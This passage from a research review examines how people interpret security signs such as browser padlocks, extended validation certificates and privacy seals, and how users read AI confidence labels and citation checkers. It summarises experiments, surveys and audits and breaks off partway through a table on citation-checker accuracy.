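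Some of the fall to 43% in 2022 may come from a change in how Turow and colleagues ran the survey. The 2015 survey was by telephone, and in 2022 nearly everyone answered online, where it may be easier to admit ignorance. That year 23% chose "don't know", and the 2023 report counts them in its headline figure of 56% wrong. Only 33% of the whole sample said that the statement was true, compared with roughly 58% in 2015. People may well have learned something in seven years, but we can't separate that from the change of method using these surveys.

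### What AI users say about confidence and sources

Surveys of AI users are newer and have asked less about what particular signs mean. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) began with hour-long interviews with eight Americans aged 16 to 29, all regular AI users. The interviewees saw mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine's side effects. Some versions labelled the answer as high or low confidence, and others gave a percentage or used phrases such as "reliable sources agree".

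A confidence label shows the system's own estimate of how likely it is to be right, so it doesn't mean that any check has passed. But one participant took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Another said that a link made it seem as if "they actually went in and did research". He also took a 100% confidence score to mean that the answer matched its source completely, which a support check would test.

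The participants didn't agree on what confidence meant. Some thought it was the chance that the answer was correct, and others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. Several switched meanings during the interview. A multiple-choice question would have recorded only one of their meanings, or all of them as if the person held them at once.

Responses from eight young people can show that a misreading is possible, but not how common it is among users. The participants also showed some skepticism. They had seen chatbots link to websites that didn't exist, and several said that confidence without sources wasn't enough. One used confidence labels to decide how much research to do himself. That is reasonable if the labels are accurate, but he said he would probably stop using AI if an answer marked as high confidence turned out to be wrong.

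In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who used an AI system at least once a month. Almost 95% said they checked its answers some of the time, 39 people said they never did, and 14 said they always did. The most common methods were searching online and reviewing the sources the AI provided. In the previous 30 days, 81% had noticed at least one inaccurate answer. On average, people neither agreed nor disagreed that they assume an answer is accurate unless proven otherwise.

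People tend to overstate respectable habits such as checking sources, and a survey response of "some of the time" could mean once in fifty AI answers. In a user study, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that hover and click rates on references stayed below 25% on every AI system it covered. This is consistent with people saying they sometimes check, since someone who opens one source in ten can truthfully say so.

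Warren and colleagues followed the survey with an experiment on 5,151 people. Confidence and source labels slightly changed participants' opinions of a chatbot, but only until they learned whether its answer was right. Neither study included a question about what people think a source link means or whether they believe someone has compared the source with the answer, so there is still no survey for citations like the ones for the padlock. A good one would let people explain a "verified" tick in their own words before showing them a list of meanings.

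## Experiments on browser signs: do people act on them?

People's beliefs about the padlock matter mainly if they change what people do. Since 2006, researchers have tested this by showing people fake websites, removing security signs from real ones and sending unannounced trial phishing emails to staff. The signs made little difference in most of these experiments, which is puzzling because about half of the people in Google's padlock survey said the icon meant it was safe to enter data on the site.

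### Telling real websites from fakes

Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst (2006), in *Why Phishing Works*, showed 22 university students and staff a series of websites and asked whether each was real or fake. Of the 19 scored sites, seven were real, nine were copies of actual phishing sites, and three were fakes the researchers had built with more advanced tricks. Participants judged 11.6 sites correctly on average, compared with about 9.5 expected from random guessing.

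Participants' scores depended on where they looked. Five judged sites only by the page itself, such as its logos, layout and wording, and had the five lowest scores. Eight also read the domain name, and two more looked for "https" in the address bar. Only seven said they looked for or noticed the padlock. Some participants gave more weight to padlocks within the page than to the one in the browser, although anyone can put a padlock image on a page.

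The most successful fake was a copy of Bank of the West's homepage at bankofthevvest.com, with two v's in place of the w. Twenty of the 22 participants thought it was real, including a customer of the bank with expert knowledge of security. Six people tried to check the site by clicking on the logo of VeriSign, a certificate authority. This opened a genuine VeriSign page with correct information about the real bank's certificate. They could have discovered that it described a different site by comparing the two addresses.

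A secure connection didn't stop people from rejecting real sites that looked wrong. E*Trade's login page for mobile users had a secure connection, but it also had a plain design and an unfamiliar address, and 77% of participants called it a fake.

Dhamija and colleagues had told participants to look for fakes, so they probably did better than they would have at home, and the study couldn't measure how often people overlook signs in normal browsing. Alsharnouby, Alaca and Chiasson (2015), in *Why phishing still works*, gave similar instructions to 21 people and tracked their eyes as they judged 24 sites. Participants caught only 53% of the phishing sites and spent very little time looking at security signs compared with the page itself. Those who spent longer looking at the browser's controls caught more fakes. Looking there may help, or careful people may both look there and do better for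 other reasons.

The most extreme result comes from *SSL?! What on earth is that?* (2024), in which 30 adults used Chrome on an Android phone to visit a bank website and a government website. One was a phishing site, and none of the 30 identified it using the browser's signs. About 15 should have got it right by guessing, so either the fake looked more convincing than the real site or many people declined to choose.

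### Bank logins without the padlock

People may take more care when their own money is at stake. Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, recruited 67 customers of one bank and asked them to look up information on its website. After a normal login, the researchers introduced a new sign of danger in each of the next three tasks:

1. They removed "https" from the address bar and the padlock from the browser window.
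2. They also removed the site-authentication image, a picture that each customer had chosen and that the bank displayed before asking for the password. A notice in its place said that the bank was upgrading the feature.
3. They replaced the password page with a full-page warning about the site's certificate, which people could click past.

The connection to the bank stayed encrypted throughout and only looked insecure. Some participants used their own accounts, while others played a fictional customer with a test account. The table leaves out people whose actions the researchers couldn't confirm.

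| Sign of danger | Everyone who entered a password | Those using their own accounts |
|---|---|---|
| No padlock or "https" | 63 of 63 | 27 of 27 |
| No site-authentication image | 58 of 60 | 23 of 25 |
| Full-page warning | 30 of 57 | 8 of 22 |

Role players ignored more signs of danger than people using their own accounts (p=0.037), so the right-hand column is the better guide to real behaviour. However, it covers only 27 people. If 10% of customers would stop when the padlock disappeared, a group that size would include none of them about 6% of the time. The result rules out the idea that most customers check for the padlock, but a cautious minority may do so.

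Several features of the study may have made participants less careful than usual. They were in a university building, were earning $25, and had read that the researchers would not record sensitive information. The bank had also repeatedly told its customers to look for the site-authentication image, which may have drawn their attention away from the padlock. But people who know they are being watched may behave more cautiously.

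People could also over-read the image. Bank of America told customers that if they recognised their image, they would "know for sure" that they were on its site. However, an attacker positioned between the customer and the bank could fetch the image from the bank and display it. One participant wrote that he had ignored the browser's warning, which was a better sign, and entered his password "on seeing the proper" image.

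### The green address bar and the effect of training

Jackson, Simon and colleagues tested extended validation (EV) certificates when they were new, in *An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks* (2007). Internet Explorer 7 turned the address bar green on sites that had one. The researchers let 27 people explore the real PayPal and Bank of the West sites, then asked them to classify 12 sites as real or fake. They randomly divided the participants into three groups. A control group never saw a green bar, an untrained group saw it without explanation, and a trained group saw it and read part of the browser's help file.

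Some of the fakes used lookalike domains, including bankofthevvest.com again. Others were "picture-in-picture" attacks, in which the page contains an imitation browser window with its own address bar and padlock. About 63% of participants thought the imitation windows were real.

The green bar made no measurable difference to people who hadn't read about it. None of the untrained group said they had used the colour of the address bar, compared with four people in the trained group.

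Training seems to have made people more willing to accept sites in general. The trained group was more likely than either of the others to recognise a genuine but odd-looking PayPal page as real. It was also more likely than the control group to accept the imitation windows (p=0.042). Jackson and colleagues found that several people had focused on the part of the help file about Internet Explorer's phishing filter, which warns users about suspected phishing sites. These participants expected a warning on every fake, so they took the lack of one as a sign that the site was real.

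The evidence that training led people to accept more fakes is weak. The trained group had seen the green bar and read the help file, while the control group had done neither. The trained and untrained groups differed only in whether they had read the help file, and the gap between them for imitation windows narrowly missed significance (p=0.051). Jackson and colleagues also compared three groups on seven kinds of page, which gives 21 comparisons, and about one in 20 will pass the usual threshold by luck. Because the help file covered both the filter and EV certificates, the study can't show what teaching people about EV certificates alone would do. The researchers planned to test that separately.

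### A phishing email to university IT staff

In the experiments described so far, people knew that researchers were watching. Ma, Reynolds and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Secure Transport Protocols on Phishing Efficacy*, sent a phishing email to 266 IT staff at the University of Illinois without telling them beforehand. The email said that an attacker might have compromised the recipient's device and that they had to log in to avoid a ban from the campus network. The link led to illinois-abuse.com, which hosted a copy of the university's login page.

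The link and the fake page used HTTPS for a random half of the staff and plain HTTP for the rest. The researchers sent the emails in the evening so that colleagues couldn't warn each other, and recorded what happened over the next 24 hours. They excluded 19 people whose behaviour suggested that they had seen through the test or were playing with it.

| | HTTP | HTTPS |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 122 | 125 |
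| Emails recorded as opened | 75 | 65 |
| Visited the fake page | 45 | 47 |
| Entered a username and password | 25 | 32 |

According to the abstract, 72.0% of people clicked on HTTPS links and 60.0% on HTTP links (p=0.17). Of those who reached the page, 58.0% entered their details with HTTPS and 55.6% with HTTP (p=0.31). Neither difference is statistically significant. If HTTPS had no effect, chance would produce a gap in clicks at least this large in about 17% of such trials. The abstract says that HTTPS "increased" both rates and then calls the results "merely suggestive", so anyone who quotes only the first claim will report an effect that the trial did not establish.

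The 58.0% is probably a misprint. The paper's tables show that 32 of the 47 people who reached the HTTPS page entered their details, which is 68%, and the p-value of 0.31 fits that figure. That would make the gap about 12 points rather than two, still not significant.

The gap in clicks nearly disappears when visits are measured as a share of all emails sent, at 38% for HTTPS and 37% for HTTP. The larger gap comes from counting only emails that the researchers recorded as opened. They recorded an opening when the recipient's email program loaded a logo, which some programs don't do. They recorded fewer openings in the HTTPS group, although the link could hardly have affected whether people opened the message.

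The most useful measure is the share of all email recipients who gave away a password, which was 26% with HTTPS and 20% with HTTP. Allowing for chance, the true effect of HTTPS could be anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about 16. The padlock may therefore make no difference, or it may make phishing much more effective. To detect a rise in clicks from 60% to 72% reliably, Ma and colleagues would have needed about 240 opened emails in each group, more than three times as many as they had.

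The researchers used a survey to find out why people had fallen for the email, but received only ten usable responses. Five respondents had noticed a security sign, but their explanations of it were too vague to be useful. IT staff may also be less likely than other people to misunderstand HTTPS.

### Hiding the company name in Chrome

Google ran a far larger experiment in January 2019, when Chrome displayed the name of the company behind a site beside the padlock if the site had an EV certificate. Thompson and colleagues hid the name from a random 1% of users of the standard version of Chrome, who saw only the padlock, and compared two weeks of their data with data from another 1% who still saw the name. Each group contained millions of users.

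If people relied on the name, those who no longer saw it should have been more hesitant to submit forms or download files.

| Behaviour on sites with EV certificates | Name shown | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Left the page by closing the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% |
| Submitted a form | 43.45% | 43.49% |
| Accepted suggested card details | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Started a download | 3.77% | 3.44% |
| Opened Chrome's information panel | 0.25% | 0.02% |

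Only the last difference is significant. Users in the two groups also spent about the same time on pages, and reloaded them or went back equally often. For forms, the sample was large enough to rule out an average change of more than about 0.4 percentage points in either direction.

Users who saw the name opened the information panel about twelve times as often, but they rarely did anything there. Thompson and colleagues suggest that some clicked on the large name by accident and others out of curiosity, but the data can't show which was more common.

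The researchers also looked separately at the 20 most visited sites with EV certificates. After they corrected for the number of tests, one site showed a difference. Users who couldn't see its name visited it about 14 times on average, compared with 19 times for those who could. The researchers couldn't adjust this comparison for how much each group browsed overall.

Thompson and colleagues list several limits. People might have reacted in ways that Chrome didn't record, such as by typing a throwaway password. The averages could hide effects on individual sites, and the data excluded users who had opted out of sharing it. The experiment also simulated only one kind of attack, in which the fake site matches the real one except for the EV sign. If the address were obviously wrong, a missing name might prompt someone to check the address.

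The experiment is also limited as a test of whether people notice danger, because the sites were genuine and carrying on was the right decision. A user who noticed that the name was missing, checked the address and then logged in would look the same in the data as someone who noticed nothing. The name also disappeared from every site at once, so after a few days its absence would no longer have seemed strange. The experiment does show that the name had almost no effect on everyday behaviour, but it can't show the effect of the padlock, which both groups still saw.

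### Wrong countries and wrong addresses

Thompson and colleagues then ran three online surveys to test situations they couldn't safely create in people's browsers. Participants saw a picture of a login page, rated how comfortable they would feel logging in, and explained why.

Companies registered in different places can have the same name. One researcher obtained an EV certificate for his own "Stripe, Inc.", registered in a different state from the well-known payments company. Thompson and colleagues studied this problem by showing 592 Americans the PayPal login page and 650 Britons the HSBC one. Beside the company's name, participants saw the correct country code, no code, or the code for Mexico, Russia or Brazil. Their comfort didn't differ significantly between the versions, and no more than 8% of any group noticed anything odd about the code. One person who did notice wrote, "I never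 noticed the MX on a Pay-Pal page, but it seems legit."

Another survey, of 595 people, compared two versions of Apple's Safari browser, one showing the company's name and the other showing the domain in green. The choice of display made no significant difference either.

In the third survey, Thompson and colleagues showed 1,180 Americans a fake Google login page at accounts.google.com.amp.tinyurl.com, an address that belongs to tinyurl.com. They tried seven ways of displaying the address, most meant to make the true domain stand out. Across all seven, 85% of people said the site was Google, and only 13% identified it by its address. No version made people significantly less comfortable. One participant felt very comfortable "because the URL looks like a Google page should".

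Participants saw pictures on a survey website, risked no real passwords, and were told to think about whether they would log in. Thompson and colleagues therefore regard the results as upper limits on how much the signs affect people. They also warn that the results may not apply outside the US and Britain.

In the survey about country codes, between 16% and 35% of those who gave reasons said a sign of HTTPS made them feel comfortable, depending on the group. No more than 2% mentioned the EV certificate. One respondent wrote that the padlock "makes me think it's secure enough to use safely". People who hardly notice a company's name can evidently still find the padlock reassuring, at least when asked for reasons.

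### How people can both ignore a sign and over-read it

People can misunderstand the padlock but rarely act on that misunderstanding, because they have to look at the padlock first. Even in Google's survey, the missing padlock mattered almost only to people who noticed it was missing, and fewer people would probably look during ordinary browsing.

The experiments and the surveys also tested different things. The study by Schechter and colleagues and the Chrome experiment removed signs from sites that people had chosen to visit and often knew well. A customer who has used the same bank for two years doesn't need a padlock for reassurance, so she loses none when it disappears. People over-read signs that are present, and this should matter most on unfamiliar sites. *Deceit and Deception*, a large study of what makes phishing convincing, found that signs of encryption had some effect on how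 authentic people thought a page was, but whether the web address matched the page mattered much more.

*Cross-National Study on Phishing Resilience* (2021) found a similar pattern among 225 people from five countries. Gopavaram, Dev and colleagues showed them 13 real sites and 13 fakes whose domain names differed from the originals. Participants earned a bonus for working quickly but lost 15 seconds for each mistake. Those who said they relied on the padlock were more likely to accept the real sites, but no better at rejecting the fakes.

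People may also look for a sign mostly when they already have doubts. The man who relied on his bank's image had just seen a warning, and the six people who clicked on the VeriSign logo were trying to find out whether the site was genuine. An interviewee in *Falling for Phishing* (2021), a study of how people respond to emails, said that HTTPS gave him "a bit of confidence" because secure servers were unlikely to be phishing sites. In *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), two participants were more likely to click on a link in a text message if the link contained "https". This evidence comes from only a few people, and none of the experiments varied how suspicious people were.

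If the idea is right, a sign could mislead most of the people who consult it and still have little effect on the total number of victims. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 people reach a fake bank page and 900 of them never look for a padlock. Of those 900, 500 enter their passwords whether or not there is a padlock. The other 100 are uneasy and look for reassurance, and 20 of them would carry on without a padlock and 60 with one. The padlock triples the number of victims among people who look for it, but raises the total only from 520 to 560. A trial would need about 2,400 people in each group to detect such a difference reliably, so Ma and colleagues would almost certainly have missed it.

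Ignoring the padlock and over-reading it cause harm in different ways. People who ignore it aren't misled by a padlock on a fake site, but they also don't notice when an unencrypted site lacks one, which causes harm when banks or browser makers count on them to notice. Over-reading harms the more cautious users, who might have stopped if the padlock hadn't reassured them. Advice to "look for the padlock" can therefore backfire, since it encourages people to consult a sign that most of them misunderstand.

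People can also over-read a check without looking at any sign. Jackson's trained participants knew that the browser warned about phishing, so they felt safe when no warning appeared. Similarly, someone who has heard that an AI system removes fake citations may trust the remaining ones even if there is no tick beside them. Testing whether people notice a tick would not detect this.

Researchers could test the explanation by giving some people a reason to doubt a website before they see it, and varying whether it has a padlock. If people consult signs mainly when they are suspicious, the padlock should affect the doubters a lot and everyone else very little. If it doesn't affect the doubters, the survey answers are probably opinions that people form when asked and seldom act on.

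## Records of use: who displayed padlocks, certificates and seals

The harm from over-reading a padlock depends partly on which sites display one. In 2009, Herley found that hardly any phishing sites did, but by 2020 more than three-quarters used HTTPS.

### How phishing sites caught up

In 2013 only 14% of the million most popular sites supported HTTPS, according to *An Update on the Lock Icon* (Chromium Blog, 2023), in which Google announced the icon that replaced Chrome's padlock. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) puts the share of Chrome page loads using HTTPS at 30–45% in 2015 and 95–99% around 2020. The share has barely grown since. The largest part of the remainder is traffic to private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router. Excluding that traffic, HTTPS accounts for 98% of page loads on Windows and more than 99% on Android and Macs.

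Phishers followed a little later. PhishLabs, a security company, has tracked their use of HTTPS since 2015.

| Period | Phishing sites using HTTPS |
|---|---|
| Mid-2017 | just over 10% |
| Late 2017 | 25% |
| Late 2018 | 49% |
| Early 2019 | 58% |
| Mid-2019 | about 55% |
| End of 2019 | 74% |
| Mid-2020 | 77.6% |

The early 2019 figure appears in Trend Micro's *HTTPS Protocol Now Used in 58% of Phishing Websites*, and Digital Transactions, a payments magazine, reported the three mid-year figures. Google's 2023 announcement refers to "nearly all phishing sites" without giving a number. According to Zscaler's *ThreatLabz 2026 Phishing Initial Access Report*, 87% of the malicious activity the company blocked in 2025 came over encrypted channels, but that figure covers more than phishing and measures traffic instead of sites.

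These figures allow a rough estimate of the padlock's likelihood ratio. Nearly all ordinary browsing is on honest sites, so page loads can stand in for honest sites. In late 2017, HTTPS covered about 65% of page loads in Firefox and 25% of phishing sites, so a padlock was 2.6 times as common on honest pages as on phishing sites. By mid-2020 it was only 1.2 to 1.3 times as common. The true ratios were probably lower, because most page loads go to big sites, and small honest shops were less likely to have HTTPS.

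A missing padlock became stronger evidence of phishing over the same period. Phishing pages were about twice as likely as legitimate ones to lack a padlock in 2017, and at least four times as likely in 2020. Most pages without one were still legitimate, because phishing pages are such a small share of the pages people visit.

### Free certificates and pressure from browsers

Trend Micro notes that HTTPS was expensive for phishers when certificates cost money. Free, automated issuers such as Let's Encrypt removed that cost. Phishers can also hijack a legitimate site and use its existing certificate. The padlock then correctly identifies the domain, but the business that owns it doesn't know about the phishing page.

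Since 2018 Chrome has labelled ordinary HTTP pages "Not secure", which gave both honest site owners and phishers a reason to switch to HTTPS. PhishLabs says phishers' motives for using HTTPS include avoiding browser flags and blocks, looking legitimate and copying the target more closely. The counts can't separate the effect of the label from that of free certificates, because both spread in the same years.

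The push for HTTPS protected people from eavesdroppers on nearly every site they use. It also made the padlock almost useless for telling sites apart, as any policy that encrypted the whole web would have.

Inspecting the certificate doesn't help much either. In *Certified Phishing*, Drury and Meyer (2019) compared almost 10,000 certificates from phishing sites with almost 40,000 from benign ones and concluded that it is generally impossible to tell the two kinds of site apart from the certificate's contents alone. Phishing sites that imitated popular targets did not usually copy the issuer and owner details in the target's own certificate, so the few customers who know what their bank's certificate normally contains could have spotted the difference.

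### What browser makers changed

Browsers at first marked secure connections because they were the exception. Netscape introduced the lock in the 1990s, and at one point Internet Explorer showed an alert telling users that HTTPS had secured their connection. Once most connections were secure, browser makers began marking the insecure ones and making the secure ones less prominent. In 2018 Chrome's developers proposed dropping the green word "Secure" beside the lock, according to Search Engine Journal.

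Browsers next stopped showing the company name from EV certificates in the address bar. Apple removed it from Safari in 2018, which led the security writer Troy Hunt to call the certificates' usefulness "as good as non-existent" in *Extended validation certificates are dead*. Chrome and Firefox followed in 2019. In Google's own field experiment, hiding the name had barely changed what users did. People can still find the name by clicking the icon in the address bar.

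In September 2023 Chrome replaced the padlock itself with the tune icon. Google's Chromium Blog post gives several reasons:

- The padlock dated from a time when HTTPS was rare, and security should now be the default.
- By a strict count, only 11% of people in Google's survey understood exactly what it meant, even after a redesign in 2016.
- Many users never realised that they could click the padlock to reach the site's settings and security details.

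Google announced an experiment with a neutral icon in 2021. People opened the site controls more often and showed no sign of confusion. On iPhones, where tapping the padlock did nothing, Google planned to remove it without replacing it. The padlock still appears in Chrome's information panel, beside the line about the connection, where it refers only to that connection. Even there people may over-read it, as many doubters in Google's survey seem to have done.

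The FBI had tried to correct the misunderstanding in its 2019 guidance, which iTnews Asia's *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status* quotes: "Do not trust a website just because it has a lock icon". Changing the icon reaches people who never read such advice.

### What Chrome does in late 2026

Chrome now asks for permission before it opens an insecure connection to a public site. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues announced in October that this had become the default for all users (*Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, 2026). They give three reasons why the "Not secure" label wasn't enough. People overlook passive signs. The label never appears when an insecure address immediately redirects to a secure one, although an attacker can interfere at that moment. And it appears only after the browser has connected, when the user's data is already exposed.

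The prompt is an active warning, so Google had to keep it rare. *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Chrome shows the prompt the first time someone visits an insecure site, and again only if they have stayed away for at least two weeks. Chrome skips private addresses, which can't get a publicly trusted certificate. In early data, nearly 95% of desktop users saw no prompt in a given week, and fewer than 1% saw three or more. The same prompt would have interrupted people constantly when fewer than half of page loads used HTTPS.

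Most sites that trigger the prompt are presumably honest, because phishers have largely moved to HTTPS. The prompt still accurately describes the connection, but users who keep clicking through without harm may learn to ignore it, as Herley argued about certificate warnings.

Chrome shows the neutral icon on sites that pass. Google's *Check if a site's connection is secure* calls this state "Default (Secure)" and also tells users to check the site name in the address bar. Someone could still over-read the lack of a prompt, like the participants in Jackson's experiment who felt safe when no phishing warning appeared. But most people probably infer less from the lack of a prompt than from a lock.

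Not all other browsers have followed. Mozilla's *Site Information panel* describes a padlock in older versions of Firefox and a shield in newer ones. A shield seems at least as likely as a padlock to suggest that the browser protects people from bad sites.

### The certificate industry's reply

Certificate companies argued that removing the EV name took away a sign that worked. In *Root Causes 32* (2019), a podcast episode from the large certificate authority Sectigo, Tim Callan summarised Drury and Meyer's comparison of phishing and benign certificates. By his account, 0.4% of the phishing certificates were EV, against 7% of the benign ones. If so, EV certificates were about 17 times as common on benign sites, a far better ratio than the padlock ever had in the PhishLabs years. The ratio depends on which benign sites the researchers collected, since a sample with more large companies would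 contain more EV certificates.

Callan also cited a Georgia Tech study. Saltaformaggio and Konte (2019), in *Understanding the Role of Extended Validation Certificates in Internet Abuse*, searched several records of online crime for 2,604,344 domains with EV certificates. They found 271 in malware network traffic, 108 on blacklists and three linked to people active on criminal forums, 382 in total. They concluded that users can treat EV as a guide to trustworthy sites.

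Their main figure is slightly wrong. They report that the abuse rate is significantly below 0.013%, but 382 of 2,604,344 is 0.0147%. They subtracted the two rates in the wrong order in their significance test.

The lack of a comparison group matters much more. The rate for ordinary domains on the same lists might also be as tiny as 0.0147%, but the study didn't measure it. The study also didn't look specifically at phishing sites, and some of the 382 were harmless. Sectigo's *New Research on EV SSL Security from Georgia Tech*, which discloses that the company helped pay for the study, notes that the malware list includes domains belonging to Apple and Symantec, probably because malware also contacts popular sites.

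The three domains linked to criminal forums show that verified names can belong to very different kinds of organization. One belonged to the Bank of Montreal, apparently a target of fraud. Another offered encrypted email and seemed legitimate, although its founder was active on the forums. The third, darktrade.biz, belonged to Dark Trade Limited, and the researchers report speculation that the company was a Ponzi scheme. An EV certificate naming Dark Trade Limited would have been accurate whether or not that was true.

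Callan compared removing the EV name to taking cancer warnings off cigarette packets because some smokers ignore them. He argued that removal makes things worse if even a few people benefit from the name. That would follow if the name had no drawbacks, but it takes up space and can falsely reassure people, as the second "Stripe, Inc." could have done. Callan answered that the police could easily have traced that company's owner. That would deter some fraud, but it wouldn't warn a customer.

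### Informative and still useless

The industry's evidence and Google's are compatible, because EV certificates can be much more common on honest sites and still not help visitors avoid fake ones. If 7% of 1,000 honest sites and 0.4% of 1,000 phishing sites have EV certificates, that is 70 honest sites and 4 phishing sites. A visitor who trusts only EV sites avoids 996 phishing sites but also turns away 930 honest ones, which nobody would keep up for long. A visitor who accepts sites without EV gets no protection from it against those 996 phishing sites.

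EV certificates reassure people on sites that are nearly all safe already. To stop a phishing attack, the customer has to notice that the company name is missing, which people rarely do. A phisher imitating PayPal therefore doesn't need an EV certificate.

An identity sign can protect people only if nearly all honest sites of a recognisable kind, such as banks, display it, and customers know this and notice when it is missing. It must also stay hard to get once criminals have a reason to want it. The low EV rate among phishing sites comes from a time when few victims looked for the name, so it may understate how many phishers would pay for a sign that people relied on. Callan argued that even $100 to register a business for each domain would make mass phishing unprofitable. That is plausible for cheap, automated campaigns, but much less so for a fraud aimed at one company's finance department.

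Software could check a site's identity instead of leaving this to the user. A password manager already checks domain names, offering a saved password only on the domain where the user saved it. Callan's co-host, Jason Soroko, suggested that a browser could accept only the expected certificate on a given bank's site, but he thought this would be too inflexible because sites need to change their certificates and hosting.

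The European Union's revised rules on electronic identification bring identity back into view by requiring browsers to recognise certain website identity certificates and display the owner's details. *EU Policies Meet Global Practices* (Dikshit et al., 2025) traces the dispute that followed, in which security researchers and browser makers warned of harm and supporters called their arguments disinformation. The Internet Society's *Supporting a Secure and Trustworthy Internet* (2023) argues for keeping certificates that secure a connection separate from those that identify an owner, because they have different purposes and need different displays. *VerifyQWACs*, a change to Chromium, the code on which Chrome is built, updates how the information panel shows certificate details when developers switch the feature on.

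### Privacy seals and the sites that bought them

A sign can also be worse than useless. Privacy seals are badges that a certifying organisation lets websites display, usually for a fee. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) examined whether sites with seals were safer than sites without them.

Edelman took about half a million of the most visited sites, according to a large US internet provider, and matched them with the member lists of two seal programmes, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine. He judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software entered a different email address in each form and counted the messages that followed. It also installed each program on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on the company's advisory board.

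| Programme | Sites with the seal | Untrustworthy sites among them | Untrustworthy share of sites without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 (5.4%) | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine | 287 | 3 (1.0%) | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The seal appeared on 0.38% of untrustworthy sites and 0.17% of trustworthy ones, so seeing it should have made a visitor slightly less confident in the site. The gap remained when Edelman adjusted for traffic and domain type. It was smaller but still significant when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests.

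He explained the result by adverse selection, in which the customers who most want a product are the ones the seller should least want. A seal helps a dubious site much more than an honest, well-known shop. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own descriptions of their practices, and it earned up to $7,999 a year in fees from each site it certified. It had revoked only two certifications in ten years, and it found that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything.

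BBBOnLine looked better, perhaps because it required sites to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory complaints record. But three bad sites out of 287 are too few to show that the seal meant much, and Edelman's estimate for sites with forms or downloads points the other way, though not significantly. BBBOnLine's stricter checks were also slow, and the programme issued only 631 certificates before it closed to new applicants.

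TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. This shows that the organisation checked something, but not that the sites it approved were safer than others.

A fairer objection is that SiteAdvisor and TRUSTe tested different things. TRUSTe's rules mainly required a site to disclose how it collected and used personal data, and a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and still comply. One certified site, Maxmoolah.com, sent 485 emails a week to a single test address. Edelman thought the difference was beside the point, because users seemed to treat the seal as a sign of good business practice in general. The seal, like the padlock, stood for a narrow check, and SiteAdvisor's data show what visitors would have encountered if they read it more broadly.

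In theory, sites should stop paying for a worthless seal once users learn to ignore it, but Edelman suggested that some users learn slowly and continue to trust a seal because of the good sites that first displayed it. TRUSTe's membership fits this explanation, since none of its 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later ratings, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. (The 2006 share is below 5.4%, apparently because it includes members outside the half million most visited sites.) Edelman had no ratings from the earlier years, so he assumed that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them.

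### What counts of sites reveal about users' beliefs

Counts like these show how strong a sign is as evidence, which surveys can't do, but they don't show what people think the sign means. Phishers may use HTTPS because victims trust the padlock, to avoid the "Not secure" label, or because the site they hijacked already had it. The counts also cover only detected phishing sites, and they give a site with one victim the same weight as a site with thousands.

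Payments are slightly better evidence. Hundreds of firms renewed their TRUSTe seals year after year, and Edelman pointed out that a firm can easily test whether a seal is profitable by showing it to a random selection of visitors. But the renewals show only that firms expected customers to respond to the seals, and the firms may have been wrong or may not have run the test.

The results that sellers publish can be misleading too. In marketing material from around 2009, VeriSign reported that customers of the online shop eVitamins who could see the green EV address bar completed 50% more purchases than those who couldn't. Whether customers could see the bar depended on whether their browser supported it, and people with newer browsers may well have had newer computers and more money to spend. Google avoided this problem in its experiment by choosing at random who saw the name.

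## Audits of AI citations and citation checkers

Audits published in 2026 suggest that tools for checking whether a cited source exists still make many mistakes. They also suggest that even a perfect checker would miss the more common problem of a real source that doesn't support the claim.

### How an existence checker works

Most existence checkers follow four steps:

1. Extraction: the program finds the reference list, usually in a PDF, and splits each entry into title, authors, year, venue and identifier.
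2. Search: it looks for the work in databases such as Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and may try the web if they return nothing.
3. Comparison: it compares each part of the reference with the closest record.
4. Labelling: it turns the result into a verdict such as "verified" or "not found".

*CiteCheck* accepts a record only if its title is similar enough to the cited one. A language model then compares the reference with the record and scores the match from 0 to 10, and two cut-offs turn the score into a label. If a link leads to a real paper whose title barely resembles the cited one, a second model reviews the case, because an invented reference could otherwise pass by including a genuine link.

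Citation checkers' errors often start when software extracts references from the PDF. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) describes extraction software that drops entries, confuses authors with titles and occasionally makes up details. The checker then searches for a reference that isn't in the paper, fails to find it and flags a valid citation. The paper's own checker, CiteTracer, has a model reread an image of each entry to catch these mistakes. It uses the label "potential" for cases it can't settle, such as blog posts that no scholarly database covers.

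The records used to check citations can be incomplete or differ from a correct citation. Tong, Nie and Zhang (2026) note in *CITEANCHOR* that a preprint and its published version may have different years or venues, so a strict comparison can reject a correct reference. A loose comparison can accept a wrong reference, because a false author goes undetected when the record has no author list.

Citations that fail a check often still lead to real work. Tong and colleagues tried to trace 423 hallucinated citations and found a single real source behind 252 of them. In 185 of those, only the author names were wrong. Deleting every flagged citation would discard a lot of real evidence.

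### Misses and false alarms

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran five free checkers on 104 references they had verified by hand. Thirty-three of the references had faults such as invented titles, wrong authors or identifiers that led nowhere. The last column below shows how reliable a pass from each checker was.

| Checker | Faulty references caught (of 33) | Faulty references missed | Good references flagged (of 71) | Faulty share of references that passed |
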